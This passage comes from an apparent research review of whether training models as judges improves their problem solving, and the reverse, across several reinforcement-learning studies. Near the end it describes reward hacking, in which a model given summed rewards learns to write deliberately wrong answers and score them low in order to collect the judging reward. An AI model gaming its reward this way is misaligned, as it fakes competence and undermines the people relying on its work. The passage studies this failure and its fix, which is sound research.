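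Wang and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on captions from the same collection. Fine-tuning reduced invented objects almost as much, to 25.5% and 21.6%. But it lowered the smaller model's general average to 48.4 and raised the larger model's only to 60.8. More accurate image descriptions were evidently not enough to produce the wider gains. The comparison doesn't show that learning to find errors produced them, because reinforcement learning also taught the models to think before answering, and fine-tuning did not.

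*ViCrit* has no format-only control, but the one from *LLaVA-Critic-R1* can serve as a substitute. Both studies used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They share seven of *ViCrit*'s eight general benchmarks, and the untrained model's scores are identical on six of those seven.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Format-only training | Finding caption errors | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 67.8 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
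| MathVision | 22.1 or 23.6 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 30.6 |
| MathVerse | 44.5 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| MMMU | 50.6 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| MMStar | 61.7 | 62.9 | 61.9 | 65.1 |
| VLMs Are Blind | 49.3 | 48.9 | 52.6 | 48.2 |
| CharXiv | 41.4 | 42.3 | 47.8 | 43.1 |

On the first five benchmarks, format-only training did about as well as training to find caption errors, or better. The model trained on captions was ahead by 3.7 points on VLMs Are Blind and by 5.5 on CharXiv, which has questions about scientific charts. Both benchmarks require close attention to visual detail. Training on planted errors therefore seems to improve perception, but most of its benefit on the other benchmarks may come from the format.

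Training a model to compare answers had nearly the opposite effect, helping most on the mathematics benchmarks and little on VLMs Are Blind or CharXiv. If both kinds of training worked by improving perception, their gains should have appeared on the same tests. The perception explanation was meant to account for LLaVA-Critic-R1's results, but it looks stronger for the caption task.

### Two skills that rise together

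Wang and colleagues also tracked LLaVA-Critic-R1's judging and solving scores over 400 training steps. Both rose until about step 200. The judging score then fluctuated, while the solving score peaked around step 350 and then declined. The researchers take the early correlation as evidence that better judging leads directly to better solving.

Any two scores that improve during the same run will be correlated, whatever the cause. One likely shared cause here is the habit of thinking before answering. Format-only training, which gave no reward for correct verdicts, raised the score on VL-RewardBench, one of the two judging benchmarks, from 50.7 to 55.6 and image reasoning from 42.1 to 43.9. The score on the other judging benchmark fell by about 2 points. If the model was also learning this habit during the first 200 steps of judge training, both curves would rise even if neither skill affected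 the other.

The later steps are less consistent with a direct link between judging and solving, because solving kept improving for a while after judging had stopped rising steadily. Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the final decline in solving. The more plausible one is that the model had begun to overfit the judging data. The other is that the judge's feedback may no longer have suited general tasks, but this training never uses that feedback to teach a solver.

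Comparing gains across models is a better test, and the *ViCrit* model that gained more as a judge gained less as a solver. The 7B model's accuracy at finding planted errors rose from 21.9% to 35.6%, and its average on general benchmarks rose by 2.4 points. The 72B model's error-finding accuracy rose only from 42.4% to 43.0%, but its general average rose by 3.4 points.

The 72B model changed little overall, but it got much better at finding wrong counts (from 26% to 40%) and much worse at finding misquoted text (from 54% to 25%). Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to an unbalanced mix of errors in the training data. So the model did learn something about finding errors, but how much a model improved at judging was a poor predictor of how much it improved at solving.

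### Imitating judgments instead

If the benefit comes from better judging, how the model learns to judge might not matter. Wang and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on 113,000 judgments, with the GPT explanations restored. Three versions updated different parts of the network, and a fourth used only the 40,000 pairwise judgments. Perception scores fell from 58.6 to between 56.0 and 57.1, while image reasoning scores rose from 42.1 to between 42.9 and 44.1.

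The researchers conclude that imitation damages the model's general ability. But much of the drop in perception may come from the thinking prompt, which alone lowered the untrained model's score to 57.4. Imitation also raised the average on the two judging benchmarks only slightly, from 61.3 to at most 62.5, while reinforcement learning raised it to 68.1. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that became a good judge through imitation would also become a better solver.

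Adding reinforcement learning after the three larger fine-tuning runs brought the judging average to between 64.5 and 67.5, still below the average for reinforcement learning alone. MR. Judge, by contrast, got its best judges by fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, though its fine-tuning examples came from a reasoning model.

### A test on robot videos, and the order of training

*PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same Qwen base model and found much weaker transfer from judging to solving. It trained judges on questions about the physical world, such as what a robot should do next in a video, using 3,258 pairs of answers with one right and one wrong in each. It then tested how well the judges solved problems on a physical reasoning benchmark.

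Both this study and *LLaVA-Critic-R1* compared ways of combining judging practice with solving practice. In the table, the general benchmarks are the 22 solving tests from *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, and the physical reasoning scores come from *PhyCritic*.

| Training | General benchmarks | Physical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| Judge-only | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| Solver-only | 56.7 | 63.1 |
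| Judging and solving mixed | 55.5 | 60.2 |
| Judging, then solving | 56.5 | – |
| Solving, then judging | 57.5 | 63.9 |

Judge-only training added 2.8 points in physical reasoning, while solver-only training added 8.8 points with the same number of steps. The two methods may have nearly tied in other studies because solver training helped less there.

Xiong and colleagues also tested UnifiedReward-Think, a judge that another group had trained with reinforcement learning on general images, starting from the same Qwen model. It scored 73.8 on VL-RewardBench, compared with 53.2 for the untrained model. In physical reasoning, it scored 51.8, below the untrained model's 54.3. It was also barely better than the untrained model at judging physical questions (52.4 against 51.6). So a model can get much better at judging one kind of question without getting better at solving another kind.

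In both studies, training models to solve first and judge afterwards gave the best results, and mixing the two was worse than solver-only training. Mixed training used the same data as the two-stage model but did worst of all the trained models, so the extra data doesn't explain the two-stage model's lead on the general benchmarks. Duo and colleagues got their best results from judging before solving, but they didn't try judging last. The margins are also small. Adding a judging stage after solver training gained 0.8 points on the general benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues give two MathVision scores for the resulting model, 34.2 and 32.4. Only the higher one would be an improvement on the solver-only model's 32.9.

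The judging stage in *PhyCritic* also includes practice at solving problems. The model has to answer the question itself before it compares the two answers, and the reward gives a weight of 0.2 to its own answer and 0.7 to its verdict. When Xiong and colleagues removed the reward for its own answer, the model scored 63.5 in physical reasoning. When they no longer asked for an answer, it scored 62.6, slightly below the 63.1 from continuing with solver training. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they suggest that adding judging helped mainly because the model kept solving problems while it judged.

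## Does training a model to solve problems make it a better judge?

For judging and solving to improve each other in a loop, training a model to solve problems must also make it a better judge. The direct test is to measure how well a model judges before and after training it only to solve problems. Some groups found that judging improved, some found no change, and some found that it got much worse.

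### Small language models

Chen and colleagues found that their judge-only models roughly matched their solver-only models at mathematics. They also tested both kinds of model as judges by having each model mark solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Judging accuracy before training | After solver-only training | After judge-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
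| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems doesn't make a model better at judging. Across their three models, training only on solving changed judging accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, an average of almost zero, while training only on judging added 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. The two smaller models fit the conclusion, but at 7B, training only on solving helped almost as much as training only on judging.

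The test is also weaker than it looks, because the solvers may have barely improved. In the earlier majority-voting test, the 1.5B model gained only 0.3 points from solver-only training. Even if a judge solved every problem from scratch, that gain would raise its judging score by less than 0.2 points, far too little to detect.

The text experiment in *SPARK* has the same limitation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only to solve problems, which raised its mathematics average by just 0.6 points, while its judging average fell from 45.3 to 44.4. Two other solver-trained models in their comparison, Simple-RL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored only 34.9 and 34.4 as judges. Liu and colleagues see a trade-off between reasoning and judgment. However, neither of those two models was instruction-tuned before solver training, so they may just be bad at following a judging prompt.

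### Larger losses in vision-language models

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang and colleagues tested four existing models that had been trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve visual problems. On two benchmarks that test whether a model picks the preferred answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself averaged 61.3, or 62.0 when prompted to think first. ThinkLite-VL-7B, which roughly tied with their judge-only model on general benchmarks, scored lower, averaging 57.2. MM-Eureka and VL-Rethinker also scored lower, averaging 59.8 and 53.9.

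The fourth model, Vision-R1, had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before its reinforcement learning. It averaged only 32.3. Guessing at random between two answers would score about 50, so Vision-R1 probably failed to give a usable verdict on many pairs.

Wang and colleagues then gave ThinkLite the same judge training as the Qwen model that had no solver training. ThinkLite scored 64.9 afterward and the Qwen model scored 68.1, which suggests that skill at solving did not help the model learn to judge.

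Liu and colleagues report the opposite result for their vision model. Solver-only training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over four judging scores from 42.0 to 50.0, a point below the average after judge-only training. But more than four fifths of that rise came from one score, on the mathematics questions in VL-RewardBench.

| Model (7B) | Average of four judging scores | VL-RewardBench mathematics | Average of the other three |
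|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained | 42.0 | 35.5 | 44.1 |
| Solver-only, trained by Liu and colleagues | 50.0 | 62.1 | 46.0 |
| MM-Eureka | 42.9 | 36.8 | 44.9 |
| VL-Rethinker | 39.2 | 32.5 | 41.5 |

Better solving probably doesn't explain the jump from 35.5 to 62.1. MM-Eureka and VL-Rethinker were just as good at visual mathematics as the solver-only model, yet their scores on these judging questions hardly differed from the untrained model's. Every 7B vision model that Liu and colleagues trained scored above 60, including the one they trained only to judge. Something in those models' shared training setup, such as how they learned to state a final answer, may account for most of the gain. On the other three scores, solver-only training added about 2 points.

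In their comparison of 32B models, VL-Rethinker averaged 5.7 points higher in visual mathematics than the Qwen model it started from, but 13.2 points lower in judging, with losses on all four judging scores.

### A base model that improved at both

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base only to solve mathematics problems and tracked its judging on ProcessBench. This benchmark has 3,400 step-by-step solutions, and the judge must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. If $E$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the error, and $C$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes, the score is

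$$F_1 = \frac{2EC}{E+C}$$

A judge that passes everything has an $E$ of zero, so it scores zero.

Solving accuracy and judging scores both rose during training. On the easier problems, the judging score rose sharply within the first 80 steps, while accuracy improved more gradually. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recognise valid reasoning before it could produce it. A simpler explanation is that a base model has had no practice following instructions, and reinforcement learning quickly taught it to finish its reasoning and report an answer in the required form. A format-only run, like the one Wang and colleagues used for vision, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

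Models trained with much more reinforcement learning are very good at judging mathematical steps. QwQ-32B scored 83.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5, while the best specialised judge in the comparison scored 78.3. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, scored 49.3. QwQ and R1 also had other kinds of training, so their higher scores can't all be attributed to practice at solving problems.

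Skill in mathematics doesn't guarantee good judging either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, scored 19.9, while the general model of the same size scored 32.6. On every set of problems, the specialist accepted at least 88% of the error-free solutions but found the error in at most 16% of the flawed ones. The 72B specialist also scored lower than the general model of its size, 45.5 to 61.2.

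In another experiment, Feng and colleagues let Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct consult its own solution while judging someone else's, and its average score rose from 45.1 to 58.8. (The paper gives the second figure as 63.9, but that doesn't match the four scores behind it.) QwQ and R1 gained nothing from consulting their own solutions, perhaps because they already work out the answer while judging. Solver training may therefore help partly by getting models into the habit of solving the problem before giving a verdict.

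Earlier evidence that solving helps judging came from imitation. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR conference, fine-tuned Google's Gemma models on verdicts and mixed in examples of correct solutions. They minimised

$$L = L_{\text{judge}} + \lambda L_{\text{solve}}$$

where the two terms measure how badly the model predicts the verdicts and the solutions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on solutions. Including solutions made the judges better at picking right answers on two word-manipulation tasks and on grade-school mathematics. Adding too many made them worse. The models practised judging throughout, so the experiment shows that solving examples can supplement judge training, but not that they can replace it.

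### Better solvers are usually better judges, up to a point

Comparisons of many models generally support a link between solving problems and judging answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Overall, a model's balanced accuracy rose strongly with its own solving ability.

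The link between solving and judging depends on how hard the problems are. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, judging levelled off at about 65% however good the solver was. On hard problems in the other two areas, better solvers were hardly better judges.

Zhou and colleagues trace part of this pattern to judges that reject a correct solution after solving the problem wrongly themselves. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own attempt. A model that gets better at solving problems should make fewer of these mistakes.

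Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found a similar link in pairwise judging. When they put the correct answer in the prompt, every judge's accuracy rose to about 95%. They conclude that solving ability limits judging ability, but an answer key also makes judging much easier by reducing it to comparing answers. Without the key, the models misjudged 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve, so they evidently don't always use what they know when judging. Rewarding a judge for both its own solution and its verdict narrowed this gap more than rewarding the verdict alone.

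Problem difficulty could also link solving and judging without either skill helping the other. In Feng and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged 73% of solutions to problems it could solve and 31% of solutions to problems it couldn't. The problems it couldn't solve were probably harder for any model to judge. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 83% and 72%, so this stronger judge often spotted errors even in solutions to problems it got wrong.

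### Judging its own answers is different

In a training loop, the judge has to evaluate answers from the solver it helps train, which is often another copy of itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as judges of their own answers, answers from the same model family, and answers from other families. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, it could also compare base models with versions that had gone through the developers' later training, which included GRPO.

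The later training made the models better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families. But when they judged their own answers, they accepted a larger share of the wrong ones, and using their verdicts to filter answers raised accuracy by less than before. The training covered more than problem solving, so these results don't isolate its effect. Still, whether a model is judging its own answers or another model's could explain the conflicting results.

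A judge's false positive rate can rise as the solver improves, even if the judge's verdict on each answer stays the same. Suppose a solver makes 40 errors and its judge accepts 10 of them, for a false positive rate of 25%. Training then eliminates 25 of the 30 errors the judge caught, but only 2 of the 10 it missed. The judge accepts 8 of the 13 remaining errors, so its false positive rate is now 62%.

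Zhou and colleagues help explain why a stronger solver's errors are harder to catch. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

A model may also favour reasoning that resembles its own. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers when the solver's writing was similar to theirs, even if the two models came from different families. They also suggest that self-judging helps newer models only a little because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in only 1–2% of those from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. A second check by the same model may find little that the first missed.

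On some hard questions, a model can accept most of its own wrong solutions. In Feng and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to one competition problem, and only 3 were right. When it judged them, it accepted 55, including 53 of the 61 wrong ones.

Small models show no benefit from solver training here either. Chen and colleagues added the 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers to a majority vote. This lowered the average score by 0.9 points before training and by 0.8 after solver-only training, but raised it by 1.5 points after judge-only training.

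Liu and colleagues' vision model did improve in a comparable test, in which it judged its answers and revised those it rejected. Revision lowered the untrained model's average mathematics score from 49.1 to 39.9, but raised the score of the model trained only to solve problems from 55.2 to 56.6. Most of the untrained model's loss came from two of the seven benchmarks, so solver training may mainly have stopped the model from replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

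### Format, and the habit of accepting answers

Training a model to solve problems can also improve its checking when the checks are part of the solution. In *S²R* (2025), models first learned to check and correct their work within a single response. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then made them better at catching errors, and the answers they accepted were more often right. In this format, a bad check can lead to a wrong final answer and no reward, so the model is also trained to check well.

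A model trained only to solve problems may check answers superficially. In one example from *Trust, But Verify* (2025), such a model had to check whether 222 was a multiple of 30. It restated the divisibility rules but missed that a multiple of 30 must end in zero.

Judging scores also depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test. A judge that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of answer scores 70% whatever the mix. A judge that accepts every answer scores 50% when half of the answers are right, but 80% when 80% are right. Solver training could therefore raise or lower a plain accuracy score just by making a model more willing to accept answers. Chen and colleagues' main text doesn't give the mix in their test on another model's solutions, so a change in leniency could explain some of the 4-point swings in both directions.

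*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes this kind of shift in very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters. If a model made many verification errors of one kind, GRPO tended to reduce them while increasing errors of the other kind. The paper calls this improvement superficial, because a model that had become better at checking would make fewer errors of both kinds.

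Learning to give right answers doesn't necessarily teach a model to reject wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues found that after a model learned an updated fact, it sometimes accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Chen and colleagues' judge training addresses this with batches in which half the answers are wrong, and the model gets no reward for accepting those.

Preference benchmarks test a different skill. Learning to solve visual mathematics problems gives a model little practice at deciding which of two image descriptions people would prefer. The lower preference scores that Wang and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence about whether the same models became better at recognising a correct mathematical solution.

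### How far this half of the loop holds

Training a model to solve problems probably makes it a better judge in some conditions, mainly when it checks the correctness of other models' answers in a subject it has practised. The results on ProcessBench and on answers from other model families support this, although neither fully separates the effect of solving practice from that of format or other training. There is much less evidence that better solving helps a model catch its own remaining errors, which a self-improving model needs to do. Judging doesn't reliably keep pace with solving under solver training alone, which is a good reason to keep training the judge as well.

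## Training one model to solve and to judge at the same time

Keeping the judge in training takes little extra work, because solver training already produces the material needed to train a judge. At every step, the solver writes several answers to each problem and a rule-based checker marks them right or wrong. Joint training reuses these answers as judging exercises for the same model, whereas ordinary training discards them after using each mark once.

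Most groups that have trained one model to both solve and judge report gains in both skills. Some gains appear in the model's first attempts, and others only when the model judges its own answers at test time.

### How SPARK reuses the solver's answers

Liu and colleagues begin with an ordinary round of GRPO, then turn the graded answers into exercises in pointwise judging, pairwise judging and reflection. In a reflection exercise, the model sees an answer and, if it is wrong, works out the right one.

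If the problem is to add the primes below 20, the model might have to decide whether 78 is correct, choose between 77 and 78, or fix the reasoning that led to 78. Some exercises show the full reasoning, and others show only the final answer. The labels come from the checker's marks, so SPARK doesn't need human preferences or a larger teacher model.

Part of this is extra practice at solving problems. The reflection prompt requires the model to give the answer to the original problem, and when an exercise shows only a final answer, the model has to solve the problem itself.

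Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 19,000 visual problems and the text model Qwen2.5-7B on about 25,000 mathematics problems. They compared SPARK with training on solving alone, on judging alone, and on both together.

| Training | Vision model, mathematics | Vision model, judging | Text model, mathematics | Text model, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
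| Solver-only | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Judge-only | 53.7 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 42.0 |
| Solving and judging | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

Training the vision model only as a judge improved its mathematics performance three quarters as much as training it only as a solver. There was no format-only run, so it is unclear how much of either gain came from learning to reason first and box the answer. In LLaVA-Critic-R1, which started from the same model, learning this format accounted for about half of the image-reasoning gain.

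For the text model, judge-only training did worse than solver-only training on both skills, and it left the model a worse judge than before. Liu and colleagues suspect overfitting to the reward. The model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 49.5 to 43.6, but its score on the mathematics questions fell only from 41.0 to 40.4, so the loss was mostly outside mathematics. Because the training didn't improve the model's judging, this run can't show whether better judging improves solving.

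SPARK's lead over solver-only training on the text model depends on a few problems. Its mathematics average is 4.8 points higher, and about two thirds of that difference comes from solving three more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and four more of the 40 in AMC 2023.

### The missing half of SPARK's loop

Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which a more accurate judge gives the policy more useful gradient updates. The improved policy then writes better answers, which this design uses to train the judge.

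The first step can't happen as described, because the judge's verdicts don't affect the policy's reward. The checker compares each answer with the key and gives 78 a zero whether or not the judge has improved. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage. They estimate that training with a separate reward model takes about twice the GPU resources, while SPARK gets its reward from a simple rule.

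Judging can therefore improve the solver's first attempts only through the shared weights. The paper's best test of this compares solver-only training with training on both tasks. Adding judging gave the vision model a modest average gain of 1.3 points, with improvements on all seven mathematics benchmarks. The text model gained 1.4 points on average, but this came from solving three more problems on AIME 2024. Its average on the other five benchmarks fell by 0.2 points.

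Chen and colleagues also saw little benefit from mixing solving and judging in every step, and Wang and colleagues found that mixing did worse than solver-only training on general visual benchmarks.

SPARK scored 2.3 points higher on vision than the mixed run, but the two differ in more than one way. Liu and colleagues credit the reflection exercises and the use of judging data from the current model for the gain. Some help at test time probably also raised the final score.

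### Does the 58.8 include self-correction?

SPARK lets the model judge and revise its own answer at test time until it accepts one. The score of 58.8 very probably includes this self-correction, though Liu and colleagues never say so. They present it as the way they evaluate SPARK, and in their self-correction experiment they list the 58.8 beside other models' scores with and without the procedure. They report no SPARK score without it.

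The fair comparison is then with the solver-only model using self-correction, which scored 56.6, reducing SPARK's lead from 3.6 points to 2.2. The lead on first attempts could be smaller still, because self-correction added 1.4 points to the solver-only model and may well have added more to SPARK, which had practised revising its answers.

Another experiment also suggests a small effect. Liu and colleagues' model averaged 56.9 in mathematics when they built the exercises only from final answers, and the same when they used only full reasoning. Combining the two raised the average to 58.8. If the 56.9 scores include self-correction too, those two versions beat the solver-only model by just 0.3 points.

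SPARK raised the mathematics average of the larger vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from 57.2 to 65.0, but plain mixed training reached 63.4. Without a solver-only run, these results don't show whether learning to judge improved the model's reasoning. Mixed training lowered its judging average from 58.0 to 55.9, while SPARK raised it to 61.0.

### First attempts in RISE

Four months before SPARK, *Trust, But Verify* introduced a similar method called RISE, with a cleaner control. RISE uses PPO to train Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 problems from the harder levels of the MATH dataset. In each step, the model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. RISE turns 128 of these solutions into judging exercises, and the model writes eight verdicts on each. The control is a solver-only version trained with the same settings but without the judging.

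The checker gives 1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer, and −1 for an unboxed answer. To judge a solution, the model predicts which score the checker gave.

| Model | Solving, solver-only | Solving, RISE | Judging own answers, solver-only | Judging own answers, RISE | Score for rejecting every RISE answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
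| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

Average solving scores across five benchmarks rose by 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 points, with eight attempts per problem and no selection among them. AMC 2023 accounted for almost all of the 3B model's gain and about four fifths of the 7B model's. On MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which have many more problems, neither model's score changed by more than 0.3 points.

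The judging scores rose by 23 to 48 points, but these gains overstate what the smallest model learned. Before learning to judge, the models accepted nearly every answer, so their verdicts were right about as often as their answers were. The last column shows what a judge that rejected every answer would have scored. The true figures would be a little lower, because the column assumes that every wrong answer is in a box. For the 1.5B model, such a judge would have scored about as well as the trained one.

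The trained model learned to tell right answers from wrong ones on MATH500. It solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its answers correctly, which is better than it would have done by accepting every answer or rejecting every answer. On AIME 2024 it solved 2.9% and judged 85.0% correctly, so rejecting every answer would have done better. For the 7B model, the average judging score is well above what either fixed strategy would get.

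As the researchers increased the number of judging exercises from an eighth of the solving batch size to the full batch size, judging kept improving, but solving rose, slipped and rose again.

*Trust, But Verify* also reports that RISE models check their work more often while solving. The share of solutions containing words such as "verify" or "recheck" rose by about one percentage point in the two larger models, and those solutions were right more often than the solver-only model's. Such a small increase can account for only a small part of any improvement, although the models may also check their work without using those words.

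Using the judge at test time helped a little more. Weighting a vote among four answers by the model's own verdicts raised accuracy over a plain majority vote by 1.9 points for the 7B model and 0.2 points for the 3B model. With eight answers and weighted voting, the 7B RISE model scored 49.8 and the solver-only model 48.3.

### A one-word judge

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, train the judge by imitation while the solver learns by reinforcement. After each solution, they ask the model whether it is correct and train it to answer "Yes" or "No", without any reasoning. Their method, RL^V, maximises

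$$J = J_{\text{solve}} + \lambda J_{\text{judge}}$$

Here $J_{\text{solve}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning objective, $J_{\text{judge}}$ is the log-probability of the right word, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on judging. At test time, each solution's score is the model's probability of "Yes".

In its main result, RL^V raises accuracy on MATH by more than 20% when the model samples many answers in parallel. That accuracy depends on both the solver and the judge, and a good judge can make up for a weak solver. Sareen and colleagues showed this by pairing their trained judge with the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That solver was right on 34.1% of first attempts, compared with 58.6% for the jointly trained solver, but the two reached similar accuracy when the judge had enough samples to choose from.

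Joint training did improve first attempts in some runs. With Leave-One-Out PPO, the jointly trained 1.5B and 7B models beat the versions trained only to solve, without any selection. This algorithm compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs in its group and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Solving was best when $\lambda$ was about 1.

With GRPO, putting more weight on judging made the solver much worse. As Sareen and colleagues increased $\lambda$, judging accuracy rose from about 50% to about 80%, while solving accuracy fell from about 54% to about 35%. Because both tasks share the same parameters, training that improves judging can harm solving.

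Practice at solving also did not clearly make the model a better judge. The joint judge was about as accurate as a separate judge trained on the solutions saved from the same run, and it should have been more accurate if solving practice had helped. Sareen and colleagues reasonably present the similar accuracy as a saving, because one model can replace two.

### Comparing two programs

The largest first-attempt gains from joint training come from programming. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 coding problems, using tests to mark its programs. The model also compared pairs of its own programs and gave each a score from 1 to 10. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, let $v$ be the judge's score for a program and $y$ its correct label, 1 or 0. The reward for that score is

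$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - |v-y| & \text{if } |v-y| \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the judge receives the average for the two programs. A score of 0.9 for a working program earns 0.9, while a score of 0.5 earns nothing. Singh and colleagues added the cut-off because without it the judge learned to give every program a middling score.

Singh and colleagues also gave both models the same amount of practice. The solver-only model wrote eight programs per problem, while the joint model wrote four programs and four judgments. The joint model still did better on first attempts, by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 2.7 on LiveCodeBench v6 and 8.7 on CodeContests. They checked that the solver-only model would not have done better with fewer programs per problem and longer training.

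The benefit depended on the kind of judging. A model trained the same way but with pointwise judging scored about 6 points lower on CodeContests, only about 3 points ahead of the solver-only model. The test used 165 CodeContests problems, so the full 8.7-point gain is about 14 problems. That gain is larger than the others from joint training, but the result needs to be repeated.

These results fit the earlier ones from Seed-OSS, where judging practice alone improved first attempts at competitive programming.

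Singh and colleagues report further gains from a tournament at test time, in which the model compares its own programs and keeps the winner. The tournament works even without joint training, raising GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6 from 40.2% to 63.9%. Pairwise judging helps because pointwise scores bunch together at the top. In one example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of 16 programs full marks, although only 4 of the 16 were correct.

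The jointly trained model scored 53.9% on LiveCodeBench v5 with tournament selection, while the model trained with pointwise judging scored 47.4% with pointwise selection. The gap reflects differences in training, selection and the solver itself.

### Does the judge need fresh answers?

If solving and judging improve each other, it should matter whether the judge practises on the current solver's answers. Two of these studies tested this by comparing judging exercises made from those answers with a fixed set of exercises.

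In RISE, the fixed set of answers came from the last step of the solver-only run. Models trained on it solved problems about as well as models trained on fresh answers, but were much worse at judging.

For V1, Singh and colleagues collected the fixed set of answers from the model before training began. Training on fresh answers gave higher accuracy on all three programming benchmarks, but only in a comparison where both models used the tournament, so better selection could account for the whole difference.

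So fresh answers help the judge keep up with the solver, which matters when developers plan to use the judge at test time. Neither comparison shows any sign that this also improved the solver's first attempts, which the loop would require.

### How adding two rewards can backfire

RISE and V1 treat a solution and a verdict as separate outputs with separate rewards. Having the model write both in one output takes less compute, but the rewards can then interfere with each other.

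Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 1 for a right verdict on its own answer, and is trained on the total. A right answer marked "correct" earns 2 and a wrong answer marked "correct" earns 0. An answer marked "incorrect" earns 1 either way, for the answer itself if it is right or for the verdict if the answer is wrong.

A model that always marks itself "incorrect" therefore earns 1 whether it solves the problem or not. If it always marks itself "correct", it earns $2p$ on average, where $p$ is its chance of solving the problem. On any problem it solves less than half the time, it earns more by marking itself "incorrect", and then it gains nothing from solving the problem.

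Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) observed a more extreme version of this in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*. When they added the two rewards together, the model learned to write obviously wrong answers and give them very low scores. Obvious errors are easy to judge, so the model could reliably earn the judging reward.

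Their solution, ADPO for short, computes one advantage from the answer reward, $\hat{A}^{a}$, and another from the judging reward, $\hat{A}^{p}$. Each applies only to its own part of the output:

$$J = M^{a} \odot J(\hat{A}^{a}) + M^{p} \odot J(\hat{A}^{p})$$

The mask $M^{a}$ selects the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and $M^{p}$ selects the tokens of the score. If the model writes a wrong answer and correctly gives it a low score, training makes that answer less probable and that score more probable. The model can no longer make up for a bad answer by scoring it accurately.

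Qiu and colleagues' second problem came from the solver's success. With a right-or-wrong reward for verdicts, more than 80% of the rewarded outputs contained correct answers, so the model learned to give everything a high score. Within 17 training steps, nearly all scores had reached 1. The researchers switched to a ranking reward, which compares each right answer's score with each wrong answer's. A score's reward is the share of its comparisons in which the right answer is scored higher. Suppose a group has three right answers, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and one wrong answer, scored 0.6. The wrong answer's score earns 2/3 because it is below two of the three right answers' scores. The score of 0.4 earns nothing because it is below the wrong answer's score.

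ADPO produced a useful judge, but it didn't improve the solver.

| Test | One answer, solver-only | One answer, ADPO | Majority vote of 8, solver-only | ADPO picks from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 62.2 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 48.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| ReasonSeg (locating objects) | 59.5 | 59.1 | 59.6 | 61.2 |
| AndroidControl (using phone apps) | 71.0 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
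| GUI Odyssey (using phone apps) | 79.8 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 81.7 |

On single answers, ADPO was slightly behind on four of the five tests, so all of its advantage came from selection. The masks don't prevent transfer, since both tasks still update the same weights. But the model judges an answer only by giving it a number and never has to explain what is wrong with it, so it gets little practice that could help it solve problems.

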